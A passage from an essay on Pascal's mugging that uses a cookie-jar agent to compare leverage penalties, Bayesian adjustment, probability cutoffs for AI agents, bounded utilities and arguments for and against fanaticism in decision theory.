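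The agent's beliefs are still very strange. Without the penalty, the same evidence would make the god about 91 per cent probable. With the penalty, the agent almost entirely disbelieves in the god but obeys it anyway, and would bet a trillion cookies against one that no god with so large a punishment exists. Yudkowsky admits he is nervous about an agent that acts on a possibility it considers practically impossible.

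In that situation, Yudkowsky would rather conclude that the prior had been wrong. If somebody gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, he thinks they should re-examine both the evidence and the reasoning behind the prior instead of settling on 10⁻⁹⁰. He accepts that this departs from Bayes' rule, but a reasoner with limited computing power cannot work out everything that its own assumptions imply. He also insists that the evidence must actually appear, so a victim should not give a mugger five dollars just because the mugger asks him to imagine a hole in the sky.

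For ordinary dangers, the penalty is less harmful than it may look. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that anyone who starts with a probability of 1/X of affecting X people must initially give humanity perhaps one chance in trillions of doing anything about global warming, given how many people will live in the coming centuries. That would be an absurd conclusion, but it is only a starting point, which evidence can change. Yudkowsky considers a much more extreme case, in which the hundred billion humans who have ever lived decide what happens to 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The penalty gives this a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits of data a second.

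Someone who could prevent an asteroid from killing eight billion people would need only about 33 bits of evidence to overcome a penalty of one in eight billion, and an astronomer's measurements could provide that. The penalty need not prevent anyone from dealing with rare disasters on Earth if good evidence is available. It becomes hard to overcome only when the stakes are far larger than the visible universe.

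### Adjusting uncertain estimates

Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) proposes another way to make extravagant claims count for less. Writing for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, he objects to donors ranking charities by rough estimates of how much good a dollar would do. He argues that an estimate is like a noisy measurement, and that the noisier it is, the more one should rely on what was known beforehand.

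His example is a website that ranks beers by averaging their real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Few people would disagree with that ranking, even though the first beer's real reviews have the higher average.

For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses a *normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that experience suggests most actions have a value near zero, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. Someone now estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes' rule averages the two figures, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

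(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

| Claimed value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Once the value a mugger promises or threatens exceeds 1, raising it further makes his claim count for less. If a typical action matters about as much as a cookie, a rough estimate that stealing a cookie will lose the agent the equivalent of 10¹⁵ cookies should count as a loss of only 10⁻¹⁵ cookies, so the agent steals it.

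Karnofsky contrasts this with multiplying a doubtful estimate by a small number. Someone who assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that their estimate is completely wrong may think they are being very cautious. In the cookie case, this assumption would reduce the expected loss from 10,000 cookies to one, which is the break-even point, so a slightly worse punishment would deter the agent again.

The problem is that the result depends almost entirely on using a normal distribution. In that distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average. A value 10¹⁵ standard deviations away has a probability with more than 10²⁹ zeros after the decimal point. An agent that started with this prior would never have assigned the theft-punishing god a probability as high as one in a trillion.

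The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment on the post that neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal one (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) is right for Pascal's mugger. The possible costs of taking the cookie don't form a bell curve, because the cost is either zero, if there is no god, or 10¹⁵ cookies, if there is one. Suppose the agent keeps Karnofsky's assumption about the estimate's error but gives those two possibilities their priors from the running example. The rough estimate is then about 1.65 times as likely if the god exists as if it doesn't. The adjustment now only makes the agent treat the estimate as weak evidence, which raises the god's probability from 10⁻¹² to 1.65 × 10⁻¹². The expected loss is 1,650 cookies, so the agent leaves the cookie.

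Karnofsky replied that normal and log-normal distributions are more reasonable approximations here than Ord thinks, and that most of his own argument does not depend on them. But a log-normal distribution can give a very different answer from a normal one. If the logarithms of the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the typical loss is one cookie, then a claimed loss of 10¹⁵ cookies still counts as a loss of about 40 million.

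Karnofsky's advice works much better for charities than for gods, because a donor usually has some idea of how much good similar charities do, whereas nobody has comparable information about omnipotent beings. He suggests asking for more evidence when acting on a claim would require more of you, and trusting conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support. He doesn't recommend calculating the adjustment in most cases.

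For disasters, the adjustment depends on how well people have studied them. An estimated benefit of 10 counts as 9.9 if its error is 0.1, as 5 if the error is 1, and as 0.1 if the error is 10. Flood defences based on a century of river records would keep nearly all of their estimated value, while precautions against a disaster that has never happened would lose most of theirs, even if the danger was real, because nobody could estimate it well.

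*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a related idea. After Pascal gives away his wallet, a friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings. How the agent at the jar should respond would again depend on how likely it thinks such mistakes are when a calculation involves a vast number.

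### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the problem behind the St Petersburg game, suggested a blunter solution: treat very small probabilities as zero, an approach known as *small-probability discounting*. A gambler who ignored every outcome with a probability below one in a thousand would consider only the first nine tosses and would pay no more than $9 to play.

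The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a version of this, arguing that no practical activity can require infinite precision. Bradley Monton, also a philosopher, argues that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death, because they keep making sacrifices for gains they will almost certainly never get. The earlier point about the law of large numbers supports him, since someone who takes one-in-a-trillion gambles will not live long enough for the results to average out.

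Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹². Before it learns about religion, it gives the theft-punishing god and the rival god a probability of 10⁻¹² each, so it ignores both and takes the cookie. Learning about religion raises the probability of the theft-punishing god to 10⁻¹¹, which is above the threshold, while the rival god's probability stays below it. The agent now counts an expected loss of 10,000 cookies from the theft-punishing god and none from the rival, so it leaves the cookie. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, it would ignore both gods and take the cookie.

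Discounting also stops the endless reversals. The rival that threatened a loss of 10³⁰ had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the agent can ignore it and all the less probable gods after it. At most 200 billion incompatible possibilities can each have a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² or more, and a finite sum always has a value.

But the threshold gives different results depending on how the agent describes the possibilities. Suppose it divides the theft-punishing god into ten equally probable creeds, which disagree about the god's name but agree about the punishment:

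| Description | Probability of each | Expected loss that counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft-punishing god | 10⁻¹¹ | 10,000 | Leave |
| Ten creeds | 10⁻¹² | 0 | Take |

The agent has learned nothing about its chances of punishment, yet it changes its mind.

*Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's undated preprint about AI agents, recounts a related objection by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted that many improbable outcomes can together account for all of the probability. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, each ticket has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning, so the agent at the jar would ignore every possible result, even though one ticket is certain to win. Smith avoids this by letting the threshold vary from case to case and requiring that it never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This doesn't help with the creeds, however. At the jar, the most likely outcome is almost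 certain (there is no god), so Smith's condition permits a threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹² and the agent still ignores all ten creeds.

A better solution is to group possibilities by how good or bad they are for the agent, so that the ten creeds count as one outcome again. Gods with slightly different punishments would still count as separate outcomes, and the agent could ignore each one. Some versions of discounting therefore rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes. In the cookie case, the agent would ignore the worst 5 × 10⁻¹² of the probability, however many gods share it. That removes half of the theft-punishing god's probability of 10⁻¹¹. The other half still gives an expected loss of 5,000 cookies, so the agent doesn't take the cookie under either description.

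### Repeated risks and sure losses

Ignoring small probabilities does not work well when a risk is repeated. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of someone who treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on 1 to 19 and taking a fortune from him on a 20. He thinks he cannot lose, but if he plays 100 times, he has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing a fortune at least once.

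Real disasters can arise from risks that are each small enough to ignore but add up over time. Suppose a reactor has a one in ten million chance of melting down in any given hour, and its operator ignores any probability below one in a million. If the operator decided every hour whether to pay for an inspection, it would never pay, although the chance of a meltdown over 40 years is about 3.4 per cent. If it made a single decision for the whole 40 years, it would not ignore the risk. Discounting therefore works badly for rare disasters unless the agent adds up the risks from all its similar decisions and compares the total with the threshold.

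The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that several versions of discounting expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss, because they violate *independence*, one of the conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, independence requires that an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefer it when a dice roll will decide whether the agent gets to choose between them.

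The jar can be made into such a pump. Let the agent reach it only if a ten-sided die lands on 10, and let its original plan be to leave the cookie:

1. Before the roll, a plan to take the cookie carries a 10⁻¹² probability of punishment, which the agent ignores. It therefore pays a twentieth of a cookie to switch to that plan.
2. If the die lands on 10, the probability of punishment rises to 10⁻¹¹, which the agent does not ignore. It pays a whole cookie to switch back.

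The agent ends up with its original plan and has lost 1.05 cookies. If the die lands on any other number, the agent never sees the jar and has still lost 0.05 cookies.

An agent that foresaw its change of mind would refuse to make the first payment. One that always stuck to its plans would refuse to make the second. But it would then take a cookie it would otherwise have left, merely because it had once had to wait for a die roll. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence still undermines discounting.

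Defenders of discounting can fairly reply, as Razdan does, that without discounting, an agent with unbounded utilities is open to Pascal's mugging. The money pump requires an exploiter who knows the agent's threshold and can control when it makes each choice, while a mugger only needs to talk to the agent. For an agent that deals with strangers, Pascal's mugging is probably the greater danger.

### A probability cutoff for AI agents

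Razdan proposes building a probability cutoff into AI agents and setting it by how reliable the agent is. Every physical machine has some probability of a catastrophic failure, such as from faulty hardware or corrupted software, that makes its reasoning or perception worthless. For a well-designed system, that probability might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Razdan argues that the machine should ignore any hypothesis less probable than such a failure, since a malfunction would better explain any apparent evidence for it.

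An agent with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would ignore the theft-punishing god, which has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and take the cookie. Oddly, a more reliable machine with a failure probability of 10⁻¹² would leave the cookie, because the god's probability would be above its cutoff. Razdan also suggests that agents could lower the cutoff by deciding in groups. If three independent agents each have a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so as a committee they would leave the cookie that each would take alone.

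Tying the cutoff to reliability makes it less arbitrary, but the argument about evidence goes too far. A malfunction explains a surprising observation well only if it was likely to produce that particular observation. Any particular sequence of 34 coin tosses has a prior probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below the cutoff, yet a machine that watches the tosses can be quite sure which sequence occurred. A broken sensor could have reported that sequence, but also billions of others. Some hypotheses that start below the cutoff can therefore rise far above it, and a machine that had permanently discarded them could not learn that any of them was true.

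Razdan considers the objection that a cutoff could make an agent ignore dangers such as a nuclear meltdown, and replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a catastrophic failure of the agent. Specialists can analyse the exceptions separately with a different cutoff, Razdan adds. This is reassuring when the agent considers a danger as a whole. But an agent that makes thousands of decisions a second may face a much smaller risk in each one, and then it has the same problem as a reactor operator who decides every hour whether to inspect the reactor.

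A cutoff also gives no protection against threats and promises whose probability is above it. If the agent gives a stranger one chance in a billion of keeping his word, and the cutoff is lower than that, the stranger can still control the agent by promising enough. Razdan therefore recommends, as an optional extra, that designers limit how much any outcome can count.

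## Limiting how bad an outcome can count

Razdan's optional extra may be enough by itself. An agent's utilities are *bounded* if its scale of value has both a floor and a ceiling. Such an agent can recognise that one hell lasts longer than another, but no hell, even an everlasting one, can count as worse than the floor. A floor removes the third premise of the cookie argument without changing the agent's probabilities.

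### Where to put the floor

Suppose nothing can count as worse for the agent than losing 10⁶ cookies. The theft-punishing god still has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, but its punishment of 10¹⁵ now counts as only 10⁶. The expected loss is 10⁻⁵ cookies, so the agent takes the cookie. Only a probability above one in a million could stop it. With a lower floor, the same agent behaves differently:

| Worst loss that can count | Expected loss from taking | Choice |
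|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.00001 | Take |
| 10¹¹ | 1 | Indifferent |
| 10¹² | 10 | Leave |
| 10¹⁵ or more | 10,000 | Leave |

Any floor on utility ends the reversals. If the worst possible loss is 10¹² cookies, the rival god who threatened 10³⁰ cookies at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ adds an expected loss of only 10⁻⁸ cookies. The total expected loss from the endless series of gods whose punishments grew as 4ⁿ falls from infinity to about 0.00003 cookies.

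A floor can also make evidence matter again. If the floor is 10¹² and the theft-punishing god and its rival each have a prior of 10⁻¹², the two threats cancel and the agent takes the cookie. Evidence from religious belief then changes that decision if its likelihood ratio is above 2, which is within the range that seemed easiest to defend. With the same priors and a floor of 10⁶, the likelihood ratio would have to be at least about a million.

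The agent's choice therefore depends almost entirely on the floor, and it is hard to say where the floor should be. An agent with a floor of 10⁶ would accept one chance in two million of the worst fate imaginable in return for a cookie. That may or may not be reasonable, but a designer who chose the figure because it lets the agent take the cookie would be adjusting the agent's values to suit one puzzle. The same problem also arises with smaller thefts. At the same floor and the same probability, the agent would still refuse to steal a crumb worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a cookie.

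The floor can be gradual. The agent could count a loss of *x* cookies as *x* / (1 + *x*/10⁶), so that a loss of 100 counts as 99.99, a loss of a million as half a million, and a loss of 10¹⁵ as 999,999.999. This hardly changes how ordinary losses count, but the agent would not give up even a thousandth of a cookie to reduce a guaranteed punishment from 10¹⁶ cookies to 10¹⁵.

### Gods who withhold rewards

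A floor protects the agent only from threats of punishment. Another possible god never hurts anyone but gives 10¹⁵ cookies' worth of happiness to whoever leaves the jar alone. If this god has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, leaving the cookie has an expected value of 10,000 cookies, and taking it is worth 1. An agent whose scale had a floor but no ceiling would ignore the punishing god and obey the generous one, while an agent whose scale had a ceiling but no floor would do the opposite.

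To make the agent ignore both a punishing god and a rewarding one, a designer has to limit both how bad and how good an outcome can count. The agent's choice depends on how far its utility scale extends in each direction, and the scale can be bounded at one end but not the other. Treating a missed reward as a punishment does not remove the need for a second limit, because it only changes which outcome is labeled zero, which does not affect the agent's choice.

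### What the axioms require

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require either limit. It covers gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and an agent can satisfy its conditions with unbounded utilities. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem does not prove that the agent should also maximise expected utility when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The post calls this further claim the "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis".

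Utilities must be bounded if the theorem's conditions also apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An infinitely bad hell violates one of these conditions, continuity, because no gamble between the cookie and hell is exactly as good as going without the cookie. The endless series of gods violates continuity for the same reason, even though each punishment is finite.

Leonard Savage's axioms allow both an agent's probabilities and its utilities to be derived from its preferences. They apply to every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including endless gambles, so they rule out unbounded utilities. A second forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, objects that this cannot by itself show that utilities should be bounded. Anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they rule out unbounded utilities must have some other reason for wanting utilities to be bounded,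 or the argument is circular.

Another option is to change the axioms. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced the restriction with a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better after we cut off its most extreme outcomes, as long as the cutoff is far enough out. Wakker's version allows unbounded utilities for gambles whose expected value is finite, such as those that follow a normal distribution, but this excludes the endless series of gods.

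### Good bets that add up to a loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utilities is vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. On bet *k*, the agent loses 3ᵏ cookies if the first heads comes on toss *k*, wins 3ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 if it comes on the next toss, and otherwise neither wins nor loses anything.

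| First heads | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Toss 2 | +8 | −9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | +26 | −27 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −81 | −1 |
| Expected value of the bet | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | |

Every bet has a positive expected value, so the agent accepts them all, and it then loses no matter which flip first lands heads. The trick doesn't work on an agent with bounded utilities, because the stakes cannot keep tripling.

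A commenter on Paul Christiano's forum post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to McGee: "The utility function is not up for grabs." Yudkowsky wants to go on living without any upper limit, and he does not think an argument about bets should change that. A Dutch book may also prove little when the victim has to accept infinitely many bets, and the agent at the jar makes only one choice.

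### Gambles worse than all of their outcomes

The argument against such preferences in *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) needs only one choice. The paper holds that the St Petersburg gamble is a problem because people who value it in the usual way cannot give it any value that an actual outcome could have, not because of infinite utilities as such. Taking the cookie under the endless series of gods has the same feature in reverse, since it is worse than every one of its possible outcomes. The agent would rather suffer the fiftieth god's punishment of 1.3 × 10³⁰ cookies for certain than take a cookie that is 99.999999999 per cent likely to bring no punishment.

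Russell and Isaacs conclude that such people pay to avoid information, reject expert advice and choose strategies worse than an available alternative. To see why the agent might avoid information, suppose it must steal from one of two jars, the first holding one cookie and the second holding two. Robbing either jar exposes the agent to a punishment drawn from the endless series, with a separate draw for each jar. The agent prefers the second jar because it carries the same risks and has an extra cookie.

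Now somebody offers to tell the agent what punishment it would suffer for robbing the first jar. Whatever the punishment is, it will be finite, and the agent prefers any finite punishment to an unknown draw from the series. So the agent will switch to the first jar after hearing the answer. It knows this in advance, and would give up as much as one cookie to avoid being told.

These preferences violate a version of the independence condition that covers mixtures of infinitely many gambles. But restoring that version does not quite force an agent to have a single bounded scale. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) describes preferences that compare options by an ordered list of bounded numbers, using later numbers only to break ties. If hell affects the first number and cookies affect only the second, the agent will give up a cookie to avoid any chance of hell,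 even though each number on the list is bounded.

### Christiano's proof

Christiano's results do not assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare every pair of options. The simplest of them uses three assumptions about preferences. Stated for losses, they are:

- **Antisymmetry.** No two gambles are each worse than the other, which also means that no gamble is worse than itself.
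- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless list of losses, each more than twice as bad as the last, in the sense that a half chance of the next one is worse than the present one for certain.
- **Dominance.** If someone replaces every part of a gamble with something worse and keeps the probabilities the same, the whole gamble becomes worse. This holds even when the gamble has infinitely many parts.

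Losses of 1, 3, 9 and 27 cookies and so on satisfy the second assumption if the agent cares about cookies in proportion to their number, because a half chance of losing 3 has an expected loss of 1.5. Now consider a gamble with a half chance of no loss, a quarter chance of losing 1, an eighth chance of losing 3, and so on. Replace each part as follows:

| Chance | Original loss | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
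| 1/2 | 0 | Half chance of 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | Half chance of 3, otherwise 0 |
| 1/8 | 3 | Half chance of 9, otherwise 0 |
| 1/16 | 9 | Half chance of 27, otherwise 0 |

Every replacement is worse than the original, so by dominance the new gamble is worse than the old one. But the chance of losing 1 in the new gamble is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of losing 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the chance keeps halving with each larger loss. The chance of no loss is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 1/2. These are the same chances as in the old gamble, so the gamble is worse than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

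With a floor of 10⁶, the proof fails at the twelfth tripling. The next loss on the list can count as no more than a million, so a half chance of it is less bad than losing 531,441 cookies, and replacing the smaller loss with that chance improves the gamble.

A second proof uses gains as well as losses, and a weaker form of dominance. It assumes that a gamble whose parts are all worse than some outcome must be worse than that outcome. Take a half chance of gaining 1, a quarter chance of losing 3, an eighth chance of gaining 9, a sixteenth chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss that follows, every pair is bad on balance. If we instead set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain that follows, every part is good. The gamble is therefore both worse and better than getting nothing. The agent's verdict on the endless series of gods also depended on the pairing,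 but Christiano's version shows that the difficulty does not come from the arithmetic of expected utility.

Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest solution, but grants that someone may have them. Such a person could treat all infinitely good prospects as incomparable, which would mean not caring about an extra dollar in every possible world. Or they could stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which he considers the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utilities. He later became more sympathetic to violating dominance.

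Several commenters would rather restrict the gambles than bound the utilities. The proof assumes that the agent has preferences over every probability distribution, and one commenter argues that unbounded utilities are fine as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. A prior with a leverage penalty might meet that condition. Christiano replies that his actual uncertainty about how many happy people there will be looks like a St Petersburg gamble. If he is right, an agent could satisfy the commenters' restriction only by changing its beliefs.

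### A chain of worse punishments

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a dilemma about large stakes without infinite gambles. In their story, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then to trade that for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and he dies that night.

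They note that the same thing happens with suffering. Begin with the certain loss of one cookie, which is what leaving the jar alone amounts to. At each step, make the loss ten times as great and its probability a thousandth lower than it was:

| Step | Loss in cookies | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
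| 25,316 | 10²⁵³¹⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Every step seems to make the prospect worse. If so, the last row is worse than the first, and the agent should give up a cookie to avoid a punishment of 10²⁵³¹⁶ at the probability it gives the theft-punishing god. There are three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* agent accepts the conclusion. For any certain loss and any probability above zero, it thinks some finite punishment at that probability would be worse. This is fanaticism about losses.
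- A *timid* agent thinks that at some step a tiny fall in probability makes up for any increase in the punishment, however great.
- A *non-transitive* agent accepts every step and rejects the conclusion. It thinks that the second row is worse than the first, the third worse than the second, and so on, but that the last is not worse than the first.

The chain supports a weaker conclusion than the cookie argument. Being reckless commits an agent to fearing some punishment at a probability of 10⁻¹¹, but not necessarily the one in the running example, because the chain's last punishment is vastly greater than 10¹⁵. Fifteen tenfold steps would lead from one cookie to 10¹⁵, but for the probability to fall from certainty to 10⁻¹¹ over those steps, it would have to drop to less than a fifth of its previous value each time. An agent could reasonably doubt that every one of those steps made things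 worse.

### What timidity costs

Among agents that maximise expected utility, the timid ones are exactly those with bounded utilities. If the floor is 10⁶, the agent reaches it at step 6, where the loss has a probability of 99.4 per cent. After that, a larger punishment makes no difference to the agent and only the falling probability matters, so it would choose a 37 per cent chance of losing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cookies over a 99.4 per cent chance of losing a million. Beckstead and Thomas consider this willingness to gamble with terrible outcomes especially implausible. They add that extra years of a bad life do not seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

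A limit also makes the agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. If the value of the world had a ceiling, and a great deal of good in remote galaxies long ago had brought it close, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would become trivial. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such distant events could not make that help trivial. A floor creates an equivalent problem. If an agent had already suffered so much that its utility was within half a cookie's worth of the floor, no punishment could lower its utility by more than that, so it would steal the cookie even if it were certain that the god existed.

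An agent whose utilities are limited can still favor long shots. In another of their examples, the historians of a utopia have good evidence that life was always as good as it is now, but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit, so further improvements add very little. The agent may then prefer a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone alive if it isn't.

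A designer who prefers a limit despite these costs may still be unsure that it is correct, and that doubt can bring the problem back. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent confident that a floor of 10⁶ is right and 0.1 per cent confident that there is no floor. If it weights the two views by its confidence, and a cookie is worth the same on both, the expected loss from taking the cookie is

0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 10⁴ ≈ 10 cookies

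and it leaves the cookie. Beckstead and Thomas show that this is general. An agent that maximises expected utility and prefers whatever all the views it takes seriously agree is better must combine their utilities in a weighted sum, and the sum is unbounded if any one of them is. The agent could avoid this by acting only on the view it finds most probable, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend. It would then ignore a rival view that was almost as probable, whatever was at stake.

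In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by arguing that decision theory breaks down when the values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational, as they have done for most of history. This is sensible advice for a person, but a machine that chooses by expected utility would need a rule for when to stop doing so, and that rule would also have to be timid, reckless or non-transitive.

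### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts recklessness, at least for gains. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value theory recommends the research however small the chance, and Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against funding it.

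Wilkinson does not trust that intuition very far. People handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a fair reason to doubt the feeling that a probability of 10⁻¹¹ cannot matter, but it does not show that such a probability matters. Wilkinson therefore argues that people who deny fanaticism have to accept something worse.

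His strongest argument concerns uncertainty about events that the agent cannot affect. A version with small numbers, based on a simpler argument in Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows how such uncertainty can favour the cautious choice. An agent can give up one cookie for certain or accept a 40 per cent risk of losing three. It also cares about unrelated losses on a distant planet, which happen to line up with the risk like this:

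| | 40% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total if the agent gives up a cookie | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total if it takes the risk | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Either way, the total will be 1, 2 or 3. The chance of the worst total is 30 per cent if the agent gives up the cookie and 40 per cent if it takes the risk, and the extra 10 percentage points come from the chance of the best total. Giving up the cookie therefore *stochastically dominates* taking the risk, which means that it is never more likely to lead to a loss of a given size or worse, and for some sizes it is less likely. Nearly everyone accepts that the dominating option is better, whatever they think about risk. If losses on a distant planet should not affect what the agent does, it should give up the cookie even when there is no distant planet.

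The same construction applies to the jar. With a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and a hundred billion equally likely losses on the distant planet, a punishment of just over 10¹¹ cookies is enough. The expected utility calculation gives the same break-even figure, but this argument does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

Wilkinson's version does not require the distant losses to correspond to the risk. He imagines an agent that is very uncertain how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, with some chance that it went extremely well and some chance that it went extremely badly. If the agent denies fanaticism, in some case this uncertainty will make one option stochastically dominate the other, even though the agent would not prefer the dominating option after learning what happened there, whatever it learned. At the jar, the agent would have to leave the cookie while knowing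 that it would be willing to steal if it learned the valley's complete history. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Russell's reply

Russell answers that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson relies on the principle that one option is not better than another if it would be no better whatever the answer to some question turned out to be. The agent with the two jars violates this principle. It prefers the jar with two cookies, but any answer about the first jar would remove that preference. Fanaticism and stochastic dominance together always make it possible to construct gambles like these. Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict his conclusion, so his argument cannot support it.

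The argument from the distant planet fails in a similar way if it depends on the general principle that unaffected losses never matter. Russell adapts a result from *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. In game W, a player loses 2ⁿ cookies if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*. An extra coin toss determines the losses in games X and Y. If it lands heads, the player loses 1 cookie in X and 1 less than twice the loss in W in Y. If it lands tails, the losses in X and Y are swapped.

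Game X then gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each loss is one less than the corresponding loss in W, so X is better than W, and so is Y. If losses elsewhere make no difference, playing X here and Y on the distant planet must be better than playing W in both places. But the combined loss from X and Y is always exactly twice the loss from W.

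The principle survives if it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument about the cookie needs only this restricted version. Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the reason for ignoring distant losses seems the same in every case. He thinks the restricted principle might still be true, but that nobody should be confident of it.

A weaker set of principles, including stochastic dominance and the requirement that a *known* background should not affect the agent's choice, does lead to fanaticism of one kind or the other. Suppose an agent counts a total of *n* cookies' worth of good as −2⁻ⁿ. Each extra cookie adds half as much as the last, and no total counts for more than 0, but there is no limit to how bad a total can count. A known background multiplies every value by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. A total of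 −10 counts as −1,024 and a total of −40 as about −1.1 trillion. A 10⁻¹¹ probability of a punishment that brings the agent down to −40 therefore lowers its expected utility by about 11, while taking the cookie, which raises the total from 0 to 1, adds only half a unit. This agent would leave the cookie to avoid even that small a chance of a punishment of about forty cookies.

The mirror-image scale, which counts a total of *n* as 2ⁿ, limits how bad an outcome can count but not how good. An agent using it ignores the punishing god but obeys the generous one. Russell's theorem implies that no agent can resist both gods while satisfying these principles and some further assumptions about how good and bad outcomes compare.

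Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent view very strange. That seems a fair verdict on the formal arguments. Those arguments still weaken the claim that fanaticism is the simple and principled position, because a fanatic must restrict its principles to finite cases, while an agent with bounded utilities can keep some of those principles in full.

### What a fanatic would do with the cookie

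If the theft-punishing god were the only one, a fanatic about losses would accept that some punishment is bad enough to make it leave the cookie, even at a probability of 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻³⁰. It would not see the oddness of this result as an objection. In the running example, a fanatic that maximises expected utility leaves the cookie to avoid an expected loss of 10,000.

Fanaticism gives much less guidance once there is a rival god, because it compares a certain loss with a single risk, and at the jar both acts are risky. If the rival's threat were sufficiently worse, a fanatic could conclude that it must steal the cookie. It may also have to set the figure of 10¹⁵ aside. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one, and they expect similar trouble with infinite punishments. They imagine descendants of ours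 who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost everything they have looking for it, when they could have built a utopia. The fanatic at the jar would likewise choose whichever act made an everlasting hell less likely, and evidence about a finite punishment would at most break a tie.

### Agents that only avoid pointless losses

Stuart Armstrong explores a different solution in *Expected utility, unlosing agents, and Pascal's mugging*. The usual defence of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is that an agent that violates them can lose something for no possible benefit. An "unlosing" agent avoids such losses directly, and need not have a utility function that explains all its choices.

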